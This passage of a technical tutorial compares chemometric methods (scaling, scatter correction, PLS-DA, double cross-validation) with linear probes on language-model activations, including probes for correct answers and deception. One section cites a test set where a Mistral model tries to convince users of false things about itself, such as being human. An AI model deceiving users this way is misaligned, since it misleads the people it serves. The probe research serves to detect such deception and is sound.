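Spectroscopists often center each wavelength but don't divide it by its standard deviation. All the variables in a spectrum have the same unit, such as absorbance, so their spreads can be compared directly. A strong band usually varies more than the flat baseline around it because it contains more signal. Autoscaling, which both centers and divides, would give every stretch of baseline the same weight as the band, even though the baseline may be mostly noise. In the ovarian cancer spectra, for instance, it would give the noise region around m/z 2.79 as much weight as the real peaks. Van den Berg and colleagues had less baseline in their data because their variables were peaks already selected by software, but they still noted that scaling inflates the measurement error of small values.

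Leaving the columns unscaled also makes it easier to compare a model's weights with known absorption bands, because all the weights then refer to the same unit.

In spectroscopy, the larger problem is often variation between rows (the individual spectra), because scattering varies with the grain size of a powder. To a first approximation, scattering multiplies the whole spectrum by a factor and adds a constant. The *standard normal variate* correction removes both by subtracting each spectrum's mean across all wavelengths and dividing by its standard deviation.

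Suppose a spectrum has absorbances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 at three wavelengths. A coarser sample of the same powder might multiply these by 1.5 and add 0.1, giving 0.4, 0.7 and 1.45. After the correction, both spectra become −0.83, −0.28 and 1.11.

*Multiplicative scatter correction* removes the same kind of distortion with the help of a reference, usually the mean spectrum of the training samples. The chemist fits each spectrum as

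spectrum = *a* + *b* × reference + remainder

then subtracts *a* and divides by *b*. The two corrections often give similar results. Both also discard real information if the classes differ in the overall strength of absorption, because a stronger signal across the whole spectrum looks just like more scatter.

For language models, the closest equivalent to the standard normal variate is to divide each activation by its length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Every activation then has a length of 1. Both methods rescale each sample without using the others, but length normalization usually doesn't subtract the mean.

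Length normalization has a different justification from scatter correction. No light scatters inside a language model, but many models normalize their own activations. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, give the formula that Meta's LLaMA models apply to each token before every main step of computation:

new value = *x* × *g* / √(mean of the squared entries + ε)

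Here *g* is a factor learned separately for each dimension, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Apart from *g* and ε, this is length normalization multiplied by a constant. Each step of the model therefore receives an input without its original length, which is a reason to think that a probe can often do without the length too. The length may still carry a little information. In one test, using only the activation's length to predict whether an answer was correct gave an AUROC of 0.62 on a Mistral model, but only 0.51 on GPT-2.

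### Outlier dimensions in activations

Leaving activations unscaled can be a problem, even though their units, like those of absorbances, don't differ from column to column, because a few dimensions can have values hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports two such dimensions in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2. At a middle layer, the largest entry was about 2,600, while the median size was 0.2. These massive activations appeared only at the first token of a text and at the first full stop or line break. Across 100 texts, the largest had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. That standard deviation is small relative to the mean, but those at three more ordinary positions were only 0.3 to 0.6. Centering would therefore remove the mean but leave a variable that varies hundreds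 of times more than most others.

The model needs these large values but makes little use of their variation. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero, the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. When they fixed the same entries at their averages, accuracy didn't change. A probe that gives these dimensions a large weight is therefore mostly measuring variation that the model barely uses.

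Newer models have massive activations too. Mao and colleagues found them in all six models they examined, which came from four families and had 1 to 32 billion parameters. The size of these activations varies widely. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) reports entries of up to about 8,000 in the middle layers of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, but only 30 to 40 in a Llama model with 8 billion. In the models with unusually large entries, very few principal components accounted for 95% of the variance in the middle layers. The result for one model may not hold for another, but a developer can easily check by computing every dimension's standard deviation and comparing the largest with the median.

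Pooling determines how much massive activations affect a probe. A probe that reads only the last token of a long text will usually miss those at the start. In mean pooling, an entry of 2,557 at the first token adds about 26 to the average of a 100-token text but only 2.6 to that of a 1,000-token text. The pooled value then depends mostly on the text's length, which is a confound if harmful prompts tend to be longer than harmless ones. Leaving the first token out of the average removes much of the problem. Scaling each token's activation vector to the same norm before averaging also helps, because the first token then counts no more than any other.

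A second kind of outlier is large at many tokens, so it also affects probes that read the last token. Sun and colleagues found 10 such dimensions in the same LLaMA 2 model, none of which was among the two with massive activations. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied "rogue dimensions", which have means far from zero and unusually high variance, in four earlier models. They measured the similarity between two words' activations by cosine, the dot product after both are scaled to unit length. When they removed three of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2's last layer, the new cosines explained only 23% of the variance in the old ones. Yet setting those dimensions to zero barely changed the model's predictions.

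Cosine similarity already normalizes length, so this result shows that normalizing length doesn't remove outlier dimensions. It can even shrink the entries in other dimensions to near zero. In LLaMA 2, the two massive entries alone give the first token a length of nearly 3,000, so dividing by the length turns an ordinary entry of 0.2 into less than 0.0001.

Timkey and van Schijndel then checked which corrections brought the cosines closer to people's ratings of how similar two words are. Autoscaling worked best and helped in almost every layer of all four models. Subtracting the mean usually helped, but it failed in the last layer of GPT-2, where the rogue dimensions had exceptionally high variance. Word similarity is a different task from detecting deception, but subtracting the mean leaves variance unchanged, so the same problem can affect any method based on distances or dot products.

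The effect of autoscaling also depends on the texts. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compared the rankings of cosine similarities in LLaMA 2 before and after standardization. The rank correlation was 0.96 for one set of English sentences, so standardization hardly changed the ranking, but it was 0.65 for another set.

### Scaled and unscaled probes compared

A difference-of-means probe uses the mean activation of one class minus the mean of the other as its weights. Training it requires only these two averages, but it does not reduce the weight of a dimension that varies widely for reasons unrelated to the class.

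Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, built such probes to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, using the last token of each answer. Their appendices allow a direct comparison for five models:

| Model | AUROC, unscaled | AUROC, standardized |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.469 | 0.719 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.729 | 0.746 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.833 | 0.842 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.857 | 0.871 |
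| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.904 | 0.910 |

Across the nine models that Cho and colleagues tested with standardized activations, the AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.91. They call these figures raw in the main text but standardized in an appendix. The appendix is more plausible, since the two columns in the table would hardly differ if both came from raw activations. The distinction matters because they use the figures in the main text to argue that the difference between the class means is visible without preparing the data. That holds for four of the five models in the table but not for GPT-2.

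Outlier dimensions are the likely reason. Cho and colleagues say that dimensions with very large values dominate the unscaled probe, and they probed GPT-2 at its last layer, where Timkey and van Schijndel had found the rogue dimensions with unusually high variance. Massive activations at the first token can't be responsible, because the probe read the last token. The layer's position can't be the whole explanation either, because Cho and colleagues also probed the last layer of GPT-2 Large, where standardization added only 0.017.

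The gains for the three larger and newer models were between 0.006 and 0.014, so scaling made little difference for them. These models had about 1,300 answers to train on. Autoscaling can hurt performance much more with fewer samples, as the second example below shows.

### Two worked examples

Both examples use a difference-of-means probe on independent, normally distributed dimensions with the same spread in each class. Let *D* be the difference between the two classes' mean scores divided by the standard deviation of the score within a class. Then

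AUROC = Φ(*D* / √2)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

In an example with two dimensions, the first has a standard deviation of 100 and a class difference of 5. The second is more useful for separating the classes, with a standard deviation of 1 and a class difference of 1. Without scaling, the probe's weights are 5 and 1. The mean scores of the two classes differ by 5 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 26, and the standard deviation of the score is √(5² × 100² + 1² × 1²), or about 500. *D* is therefore 0.052 and the AUROC is 0.51.

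Autoscaling divides the first dimension by 100, so the class differences become 0.05 and 1, and both standard deviations become 1. The mean scores differ by 0.05² + 1², and their standard deviation is √(0.05² + 1²). Both are almost 1, so the AUROC is 0.76, which is about the best any linear probe could achieve on these two dimensions.

More data would not fix the unscaled probe, because the calculation already assumes that the class means are known exactly. With 20 samples per class, the estimated difference in the wide dimension would have the wrong sign about 44% of the time, and in those cases the AUROC would usually be about 0.49. A score slightly below chance, like GPT-2's 0.469, is therefore unsurprising when a wide and nearly useless dimension dominates the probe.

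**One useful dimension and many low-variance ones.** The useful dimension again has a standard deviation of 1 and a class difference of 1. This time there are also 100 noise dimensions with a standard deviation of 0.01 and no class difference. With 20 samples per class, the probe's estimate of each class difference is off by about √(2/20), or 0.32, of that dimension's standard deviation.

Without scaling, each noise dimension has a weight of about 0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The 100 noise dimensions together add almost nothing to the score, and the AUROC is 0.76. Autoscaling raises each one's standard deviation to 1 and its typical weight to 0.32. The squares of 100 such weights add up to about 10, compared with 1 for the useful dimension. The score's standard deviation is therefore about √11, or 3.3, while the mean scores still differ by about 1. *D* falls to 0.30 and the AUROC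 to 0.58.

Here more data does help, because it brings the noise weights closer to zero. With 200 samples per class, the autoscaled probe would reach 0.69, and with 2,000 it would reach 0.75. (These figures divide by the spread within a class. The standard deviation of all samples together also includes the difference between the classes, and using it would lower the 0.58 to 0.57.)

Pareto scaling gives 0.57 in the first example and 0.76 in the second. It avoids the harm autoscaling does to dimensions with little spread, but only partly reduces the influence of a dimension with 100 times the spread of the useful one.

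### Choosing a method

The second example resembles a spectrum with one informative band and a long flat baseline, so spectroscopists have good reason not to autoscale. Activations with outlier dimensions look more like the first example. The limited figures from Sun and colleagues suggest that ordinary entries have fairly similar spreads, in which case autoscaling barely changes their relative scale and mainly shrinks the few outliers. The spectroscopists' habit of leaving columns unscaled therefore doesn't carry over to such activations, but in both fields the choice depends on whether a large spread reflects useful signal.

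Autoscaling is a sensible default for a difference-of-means probe when a few dimensions vary far more than the rest and there are hundreds of samples per class. With only a few dozen samples per class, a developer could drop or clip the outlier dimensions and leave the others unchanged, which avoids both problems in the examples. Autoscaling is also appropriate when the variables have no common unit, such as when a classifier combines activations with text length. Centering is enough when all the variables have similar spreads.

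Some classifiers give the same predictions however the variables are scaled. In ordinary least squares, logistic regression without a penalty and linear discriminant analysis, multiplying a variable by 100 divides its weight by 100. Scaling doesn't affect decision trees either, because they compare one variable at a time with a cut-off. But the first three methods need more samples than variables to have a unique solution, and probes on activations often don't have that many samples.

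Developers usually solve that problem by penalizing large weights, which makes the classifier depend on scale again. To have the same influence as a variable with a standard deviation of 1, a variable with a standard deviation of 0.01 needs a weight 100 times as large. If the penalty grows with the square of the weight, it is 10,000 times as large. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, support vector machines and PLS-DA also depend on scale.

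*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) notes that most earlier studies trained linear probes on raw activations, and that standardization can't change whether a flat boundary separates two classes. But many boundaries may separate the same training samples, and scaling affects which one a penalized probe learns. A trained probe can at least learn to give a useless outlier dimension a small weight. Li and Subramani's penalized linear probes for grammatical features stayed accurate even in layers where a few outlier dimensions held most of the variance.

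Centering can also remove a known nuisance. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) describes probes that use two versions of each claim, one followed by "Yes" and one by "No". Most of the difference between the two activations comes from the added word, so the method subtracts the mean of each group from the activations in that group. This is safe because every claim appears in both groups. Centering each dataset separately would be a mistake if all the harmful prompts came from one dataset and all the harmless ones from another, because it would also remove the difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

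### Taking the constants from training samples only

Every method that works on columns needs constants, such as *m* and *s*. The developer should compute them from the training samples and apply the same numbers to every later sample. If test samples contribute to the constants, they influence the detector they are supposed to test. In cross-validation, the developer should therefore recompute the constants from each training portion, as Cho and colleagues did.

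Rescaling a test set by its own mean and standard deviation can make a detector look better or worse than it is. Suppose a test set contains only harmful prompts. Subtracting its mean moves the average harmful prompt to the position of the average training prompt, so a detector that worked well may now miss about half of them. With a balanced test set, the rescaling tends to make the detector look better than it is. If the new activations have all shifted in one direction, subtracting their mean cancels the shift and hides the errors it would have caused in use. A deployed detector usually can't make this correction because it has to judge each conversation as it arrives, before there is a full test set to average.

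Scaling with fixed constants adds no computation when the detector runs. If the probe has weight *w* for a variable autoscaled with training mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the developer can replace *w* with *w*/*s*, subtract *wm*/*s* from the constant *b*, and apply the probe directly to raw activations. Length normalization and the standard normal variate use only the sample itself, so they need no stored constants. Multiplicative scatter correction needs a stored reference spectrum, which should also come from the training samples.

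## Fitting the classifier: PLS-DA and linear probes

After scaling the variables, the developer fits a classifier. Chemists often use PLS-DA, while developers of activation detectors often use difference-of-means probes or logistic regression. All three are linear and closely related mathematically. They differ mainly in how much they adjust the weights for correlations between variables. This adjustment can help a lot when there are many samples, but with few samples it mostly fits noise.

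### The PLS-DA algorithm

Partial least squares was designed to predict a number, so the chemist first codes the two classes as numbers. Lee and colleagues give 1 and 0 as the typical codes, with −1 sometimes replacing 0. Let *y* be the column of codes and *X* the matrix of spectra, after subtracting the mean from every column of both. The algorithm then goes through four steps:

1. Compute *w* = *X*ᵀ*y* and divide it by its length. Each entry of *w* is proportional to one variable's covariance with the class code.
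2. Project the samples onto *w*. The result, *t* = *Xw*, holds one score per sample.
3. Regress the class code and every variable on the score. This gives one slope for the code, *q* = *y*ᵀ*t* / *t*ᵀ*t*, and a column of slopes for the variables, *p* = *X*ᵀ*t* / *t*ᵀ*t*, which chemists call the loadings.
4. Subtract the fitted parts, so that *X* becomes *X* − *tp*ᵀ and *y* becomes *y* − *qt*.

Each pass produces one component, and the next pass works on what is left. To predict the code of a new sample, the chemist sums *q* times *t* over all the components and adds back the mean code. Every score is a weighted sum of the original variables, so the model reduces to one weight per variable. These combined weights are *b* = *W*(*P*ᵀ*W*)⁻¹*q*, where the columns of *W* and *P* are the weights and loadings from each pass, and *q* is now the vector of all the slopes.

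Principal component analysis, by contrast, does not use the class labels, which is why the classes in Zhang and colleagues' seed spectra still overlapped when plotted along the principal components. *Partial least squares for discrimination* (2003) gives a formal argument for preferring PLS to principal components for separating classes.

### One component, all components and the range between

Suppose each class has *n*/2 samples, coded +1 and −1. Multiplying *X*ᵀ by *y* then adds up the positive samples and subtracts the negative ones:

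*X*ᵀ*y* = (*n*/2)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)

where *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the class means. The first component therefore points along the difference of means, and a difference-of-means probe is PLS-DA with one component. Brereton and Lloyd (2014), in *Partial least squares discriminant analysis*, showed that for two classes of equal size, this classifier gives the same results as assigning each sample to the class with the nearer mean. The points equally far from both means form a flat boundary, halfway between them and perpendicular to the line that joins them.

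Cho and colleagues' results for their probes of correct and incorrect answers support this. On all nine models with both results available, the standardized difference-of-means probe and one-component PLS-DA have the same AUROC to three decimals. The paper lists them in separate tables, as if they were different methods.

At the other end of the range, Brereton and Lloyd showed that PLS-DA with all its nonzero components is equivalent to linear discriminant analysis (LDA), again for equal classes. LDA uses the weights

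*w* = *Σ*⁻¹(*m*₁ − *m*₀)

where *Σ* is the covariance matrix of the variables within a class. If both classes are normally distributed with the same *Σ*, and *Σ* is known exactly, no other classifier has a higher AUROC.

Suppose an adulterant raises a food's absorbance by 1 at one wavelength and has no effect at a second. Moisture varies from sample to sample and affects both readings, so within each class they each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The difference-of-means probe gives the second wavelength zero weight and reaches an AUROC of 0.76. LDA weights the two wavelengths in the ratio 1 to −0.8, which subtracts much of the variation due to moisture, and reaches 0.88. With only two variables, PLS-DA matches LDA when it uses two components.

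*Σ* is hard to estimate. For activations with 4,096 dimensions, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and if there are fewer samples than variables, the estimate has no inverse. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, LDA did worse than one-component PLS-DA on all nine models, with an AUROC of 0.549 against 0.719 on GPT-2 and 0.840 against 0.842 on Qwen2 7B. Noise in the estimated covariances is a better explanation for this than their suggestion that LDA suffers from producing only one direction. A two-class PLS-DA model also ends up with one direction, however many components it has.

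*Using Partial Least Squares Discriminant Analysis (PLSDA) for Linear Discriminant Analysis (LDA)* (Gallagher, 2023) shows that PLS-DA becomes LDA if the chemist first transforms the data so that the variables are uncorrelated within classes and have equal variances. In such data, the difference of means is already the best direction for separating the classes.

Logistic regression fits a probability instead of a class code, but varying the penalty on large weights moves it along a similar range. Under a very strong penalty, all the weights are close to zero, so the model gives every sample nearly the same probability. Every sample in a class then has the same influence on the weights, so the weights are again proportional to the difference between the class means.

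| Classifier | Least adjustment for correlations | Most adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| PLS-DA | One component: difference of means | All components: LDA, if *Σ* has an inverse |
| LDA with a penalty | Strong penalty: difference of means | No penalty: LDA |
| Logistic regression with a penalty | Strong penalty: difference of means | Very weak penalty: the boundary with the widest gap, if one can separate the training samples |

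Logistic regression needs a penalty on its weights when a flat boundary separates the training classes. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that scaling up the weights of such a boundary always improves the fit, so without a penalty they grow forever. Gao and colleagues tested six models on six datasets, using validation data to choose the penalty for each layer. At the best layer, average accuracy was 86.6%, about 3 points higher than with a preset penalty and 4 points higher than with a difference-of-means probe. Some of the 4-point gain may come from standardizing the activations, which they did only for the logistic probe. When they repeatedly dropped a random 20% of the samples, the difference-of-means direction was more stable on average than the logistic one.

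The gap can be much larger for deception. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. One of its four test sets contained attempts to convince a user of something false about the model itself, such as that it was human. At the deeper of two layers, logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.84 on this set, compared with 0.44 for the difference-of-means probe. On the other three sets, the two probes differed by at most 0.06 and neither exceeded 0.64.

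### Unequal class sizes

If the chemist centers the variables, the first component points along the difference of the class means even when the class sizes are unequal. With *n*₁ and *n*₀ samples in the classes and codes of 1 and 0, *X*ᵀ*y* equals (*n*₁*n*₀/*n*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀). Without centering, codes of +1 and −1 give *n*₁*m*₁ − *n*₀*m*₀, which can point mostly along the mean of the larger class.

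The cut-off does change. A common rule assigns a sample to class 1 if its predicted code exceeds 0.5. Suppose a developer trains one-component PLS-DA on 10 deceptive and 90 honest texts, and the class means lie two standard deviations apart along the score. The average code is only 0.1, so few predictions reach 0.5. The cut-off is 1.2 standard deviations beyond the mean of the deceptive class, so the detector catches about 11% of deceptive texts. A cut-off halfway between the class means would catch 84%, with a false positive rate of 16%. The AUROC is 0.92 in both cases because the cut-off doesn't affect how the texts are ranked.

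The developer can avoid this by placing the cut-off halfway between the mean scores of the two classes. Gallagher's version centers the data on the average of the class means, which gives both classes equal influence whatever their sizes. Logistic regression has the same problem, because its constant reflects the share of positives in the training data.

### Why separating the training data proves nothing

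A linear classifier separates *n* samples if its weights and constant give every positive a score of +1 and every negative a score of −1. This requirement gives *n* linear equations with *p* + 1 unknowns. If *p* is at least *n* − 1 and the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), the equations can be solved for any labels. For example, a line can separate three such points in a plane under all eight labellings.

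Adding samples doesn't remove the problem at once. Four points in a plane can still be separated under 14 of their 16 labellings. Thomas Cover published the general result in 1965. For *n* points and *p* variables, the share of labellings that a flat boundary can separate is

2^(1 − *n*) × [C(*n* − 1, 0) + C(*n* − 1, 1) + … + C(*n* − 1, *p*)]

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) retraces the proof, which adds one point at a time, and notes that the share is one half when there are twice as many points as adjustable weights. With 4,096 dimensions and a constant, that means 8,194 texts. The change around this number is abrupt, since over 98% of labellings are separable with 8,000 texts but only about 1% with 8,400.

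Most probes have far fewer training texts than that. Gao and colleagues note that a flat boundary can often separate labelled activations almost completely. In one of Cho and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, a linear classifier had an AUROC of 1.00 on its training answers, but their best GPT-2 result on held-out questions is 0.80. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, so Cover's halfway point is 1,538 samples. Cho and colleagues usually trained on about 1,300 answers, which is few enough for a flat boundary to separate almost any random labelling.

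### Score plots and pictures of activations

Chemists often present a PLS-DA model as a score plot, a scatter plot of the samples on the first two components. Papers on language models contain similar plots, with honest texts in one cloud and deceptive texts in another. If the axes were fitted using the labels of the plotted samples, the plot can show two clouds even when the classes do not differ.

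The size of this effect is easy to calculate for the first component. Suppose the activations are pure noise, with *p* independent dimensions of equal variance, and the developer splits *n* texts at random into two equal groups. The group means differ slightly by chance in every dimension, and the first component adds up all these chance differences. Along that component, the two groups' training samples lie about

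2√(*p*/*n*)

standard deviations apart. For 100 texts and 4,096 dimensions, the gap is 12.8 standard deviations, and the plot shows two clouds with wide empty space between them. For new texts, the expected gap is zero. Real activations are correlated and behave as if they had fewer dimensions, but even 100 independent dimensions would put the groups two standard deviations apart.

Bevilacqua and Bro (2020), in *Can We Trust Score Plots?*, demonstrated the problem using simulated and real data. In the simulation, only 10 of 360 variables carried information about the class. They fitted a two-component model to 40 samples and kept 1,960 for testing. In the score plot, the two classes looked perfectly separated in the training samples but overlapped heavily in the test samples.

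The real data came from blood samples of 838 women who were healthy at the time, half of whom received a cancer diagnosis within five years. Bevilacqua and Bro fitted models to 240 of the samples. An ordinary PLS-DA plot of the first two components did not clearly separate the two groups. They then plotted the same data with OPLS-DA, a variant that puts the predictive variation on the first axis, and the groups separated almost perfectly in the training samples. The separation disappeared in the test samples. They had deliberately made the training set small enough to overfit, and the original study, which trained on far more samples, did not have this problem. The example still shows that changing the plotting method can make groups look well separated without improving the predictions.

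Bevilacqua and Bro recommend plotting only the scores of samples that the model was not fitted to. In cross-validation, the components can flip sign or rotate from one fold to the next, so the chemist must align them before plotting. Bevilacqua and Bro also suggest that journals reject plots of training scores unless the model predicts new samples about as well as it fits the training samples.

Ranking models by how clearly their classes separate in a plot can also give the wrong order. Cho and colleagues plotted correct and incorrect answers along three PLS components and found the clearest separation in the GPT-2 models, whose probes had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.84. The newer models' classes overlapped more, yet their probes reached 0.92 to 0.97.

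### How many components activations support

Cho and colleagues ran the most direct test of PLS-DA's main setting on activations. They used 11 models from five families, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Each question had a correct and an incorrect answer. The models read each question with an answer supplied instead of writing their own, and the researchers took the activation at the last token from the layer that worked best for each model.

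They compressed the activations to between 1 and 32 PLS components and trained a probe on these components. In five-fold cross-validation, they kept all answers to the same question in the same fold and fitted the components only on the training folds. The table shows the AUROC for six of the models.

| Model | 1 component | Best result | 32 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.758 (3 components) | 0.621 |
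| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.814 | 0.873 (8) | 0.810 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.817 | 0.861 (3) | 0.751 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.860 | 0.902 (5) | 0.849 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.895 | 0.931 (2) | 0.890 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.927 | 0.951 (2) | 0.939 |

All 11 models did best with two to eight components. Using the best number instead of one raised AUROC by 0.024 to 0.068, so some adjustment for correlations is worthwhile. But nine of the 11 had a lower AUROC with 32 components than with one, so too much adjustment can be worse than none.

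Cho and colleagues conclude that the information about correctness occupies only two to eight dimensions, but the decline doesn't establish this. With a fixed number of labels, later components increasingly fit noise even if they also contain signal, so more labels might raise the best number of components. In a separate run on Qwen2 7B, the best number was 12 for TruthfulQA and between 2 and 5 for three other datasets. Methods that remove information also give conflicting counts. A probe on Qwen2 7B still reached 0.75 after the researchers removed 32 directions one by one, each found by a new classifier. A different method reduced probe performance on the same model to chance by removing a single direction. The number of useful components is therefore better treated as a setting that suits the data than as a property of the model.

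The paper's other main result is that two class means can replace a trained classifier. Cho and colleagues projected the answers onto eight PLS components and scored each one by its distances to the mean of the correct answers and the mean of the incorrect ones. On nine models, the AUROC was within 0.02 of a logistic probe's in the same space, and it was lower on only one. However, PLS had already used the labels to choose that space, and without the projection, the difference-of-means probe scored 0.034 to 0.081 lower. The agreement therefore shows that the last step can be very simple once PLS has done most of the fitting. Small differences between methods deserve caution, because the paper gives GPT-2's linear probe an AUROC of 0.80 in one table and 0.754 in another.

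A rough detector needed few labels. On GPT-2, the distance method reached an AUROC of 0.60 with 5 labelled answers, 0.69 with 25 and 0.76 with 100. With 25 labels, it achieved about 70% of the full-data improvement over random guessing, which would score 0.5. Cho and colleagues describe this result as 90% of the full-data value, but random guessing would give about 65% of that value. On Qwen2 7B, the method's AUROC rose from 0.78 with 25 labels to 0.907 with 400, compared with 0.894 for a logistic probe with 400 labels.

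Choosing the best of several settings can inflate a result, so Cho and colleagues also ran a double cross-validation, which chooses the setting in an inner loop and measures performance in an outer one. It gave 0.905 for Qwen2 7B and 0.788 for GPT-2 Large, compared with 0.910 and 0.761 from ordinary cross-validation, and they conclude that their selection caused no inflation. But the ordinary figures came from a model fixed at eight components, not from the best result in the sweep, so the comparison doesn't measure how much choosing the best number of components inflates the result. It also covers only two of the 11 models, and the options listed for the inner loop are numbers of components, not layers. The choice of layer mattered much more, since with five components the AUROC for one model ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 depending on the layer.

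Qwen2 7B's detector also did worse on the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions, scoring 0.688, compared with 0.957 on supplied answers.

### Reading the weights

Correlated variables make a classifier's largest weights an unreliable guide to which variables matter. Suppose two neighbouring wavelengths always have identical readings. A classifier can put a weight of 1 on the first and 0 on the second, or 5 on the first and −4 on the second, and every prediction will be the same. A penalty on squared weights leads to an equal split, because two weights of ½ have a smaller sum of squares than a single weight of 1. A broad absorption band may therefore get many small weights, while a narrow peak with the same information gets one large weight.

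A variable can also have a large weight without differing between the classes. In the adulterated food example, LDA gives the second wavelength a weight of −0.8 because the absorbance there helps correct for moisture. The negative weight does not mean that the adulterant lowers the absorbance at that wavelength.

The weights of the first PLS component are easier to interpret because they are the difference between the class means. Brereton and Lloyd conclude that PLS-DA has no significant advantage over traditional methods for classification and call it "an algorithm full of dangers". They still value its weights and loadings for exploring data, such as finding the peaks that distinguish two groups. A confound will also appear in the difference between the means, so these peaks are candidates for further testing.

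Later components are harder to interpret because their axes are partly arbitrary. Two components span a plane, and rotating the axes within that plane changes every score without changing what a linear classifier can predict from them. Cho and colleagues therefore decline to assign a meaning to any single component. Scores and loadings also depend on the software. Brereton and Lloyd (2018) compared two common PLS-DA algorithms in *Partial least squares discriminant analysis for chemometrics and metabolomics* and found that these values differed even though the classifications and weights were identical.

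In activation probes, large weights also do not reliably show which parts of a probe will work on other data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and tested it on reports that concealed insider trading, where its AUROC was 0.706. Restricting the probe to the principal components with the largest weights gave about the same result, but restricting it to another set of 13 components raised the AUROC to about 0.93. They found those 13 using labels from the insider-trading data, so the result is an upper limit, not a method a developer could use on unlabelled data. It does show that the training data contained a more general direction, which the size of the weights did not reveal.

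Refitting the probe on random subsets of the data, as Gao and colleagues did, shows whether its direction is stable enough to interpret, but even a stable direction can reflect a confound.

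## Choosing settings without leaking test data: cross-validation

Fitting a classifier does not determine all of its settings, such as the number of PLS components, the penalty on large weights or the layer that a probe reads. Developers usually choose these by trying several values and comparing the results on samples left out of the fitting. The best result tends to overstate later performance, because it is partly due to luck with those samples. To avoid this, developers can choose settings on some samples and measure performance on others, and cross-validation makes this possible even with few samples.

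### Single and double cross-validation

In *k*-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the samples into *k* groups, called folds. The developer fits the classifier on all folds but one, predicts the samples in the remaining fold, and repeats this *k* times, leaving out a different fold each time. If each fold contains only one sample, the method is called leave-one-out cross-validation.

In single cross-validation, the developer does this for every candidate setting, picks the one with the fewest errors, and reports its error count. The classifier that predicts a sample is never fitted on that sample, but the developer uses all the samples to choose the setting.

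Double cross-validation adds an outer loop:

1. Divide the samples into outer folds and set one of them aside.
2. Run single cross-validation on the remaining samples to choose a setting.
3. Refit the classifier with that setting on all the remaining samples.
4. Predict the samples in the fold set aside in step 1.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for every outer fold, and compute the performance from the predictions made in step 4.

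The developer has to do everything that learns from the data within steps 2 and 3, including calculating scaling constants and selecting variables. Camacho (2025), in *A Set of Rules for Model Validation*, shows what goes wrong otherwise, using 20 samples with 1,000 variables of random noise. Selecting the most promising variables on all 20 samples before running double cross-validation produced a model that seemed to predict fairly well. When the selection was done in the inner loop instead, the model no longer seemed to predict the outcome. Among 1,000 noise variables, the one that best matches the outcome in 20 samples will typically correlate with it at about 0.7. That match includes the samples that the outer loop later sets aside, so testing on them can't reveal that it arose by chance. A developer would make the same mistake by using all the labelled texts to find the best layer and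 then cross-validating a probe on that layer alone.

Camacho recommends checking for leakage by running the complete procedure on random data or shuffled labels. If the procedure still appears to predict something, information is leaking from the test samples.

Different outer folds can lead to different settings, so double cross-validation measures the whole procedure of choosing settings and fitting, rather than one particular classifier. To get a detector to use, the developer can apply steps 2 and 3 to all the samples, or keep the classifiers from the outer loop and average their scores. For linear probes that read the same layer with mean pooling, averaging the scores is the same as averaging the weights, so the combined detector needs no more compute to run than a single probe.

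### How optimistic each method is

The 23 urine spectra mentioned earlier came from 11 men and 12 women. Chemists used them to measure how much each method underestimates error, with PLS-DA as the classifier and sex as the label. They shuffled the labels 2,000 times, which removed any real link between spectrum and label, so an unbiased test should average 11.5 errors in 23 predictions. For each shuffle, they repeated the cross-validation 20 times with different folds and averaged the number of errors.

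| Method | Mean errors with shuffled labels |
|---|---|
| Predicting the training samples | 1.5 |
| Single cross-validation | 10.0 |
| Double cross-validation | 11.5 |

For the first row, the chemists used single cross-validation to choose the number of components, then fitted the model to all 23 samples and predicted those same 23. Choosing the setting carefully evidently does not correct for testing on the training data.

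Single cross-validation came much closer to the correct accuracy of 50% on random labels, but it still gave about 57%. That bias came from choosing just one setting, the number of components.

With the true labels, double cross-validation gave an average of 3.35 errors and an AUROC of 0.80. None of the 2,000 label shuffles gave so few errors, so the spectra contain information about sex. The AUROC can be this low despite an accuracy of 85% if a few samples score far on the wrong side of the threshold. Across 1,000 models built from different divisions of the data, one woman's sample was classified as male almost every time. Seven samples were always classified correctly, but some others were wrong in nearly half the models, so their predictions depended mostly on who else was in the training set.

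The result of a single run can depend on the folds too. Triba, Le Moyec and colleagues (2015) warn in *PLS/OPLS models in metabolomics* that reordering the rows of a dataset can change whether a PLS-DA model is judged significant, because a widely used program assigns samples to folds by position. Camacho repeated double cross-validation ten times on simulated data to compare four versions of PLS. Ordinary PLS came last in one repetition and first in another. Repeating the procedure with new random folds is therefore worthwhile, especially when two methods perform similarly.

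### Noise, dimensions and resampling schemes

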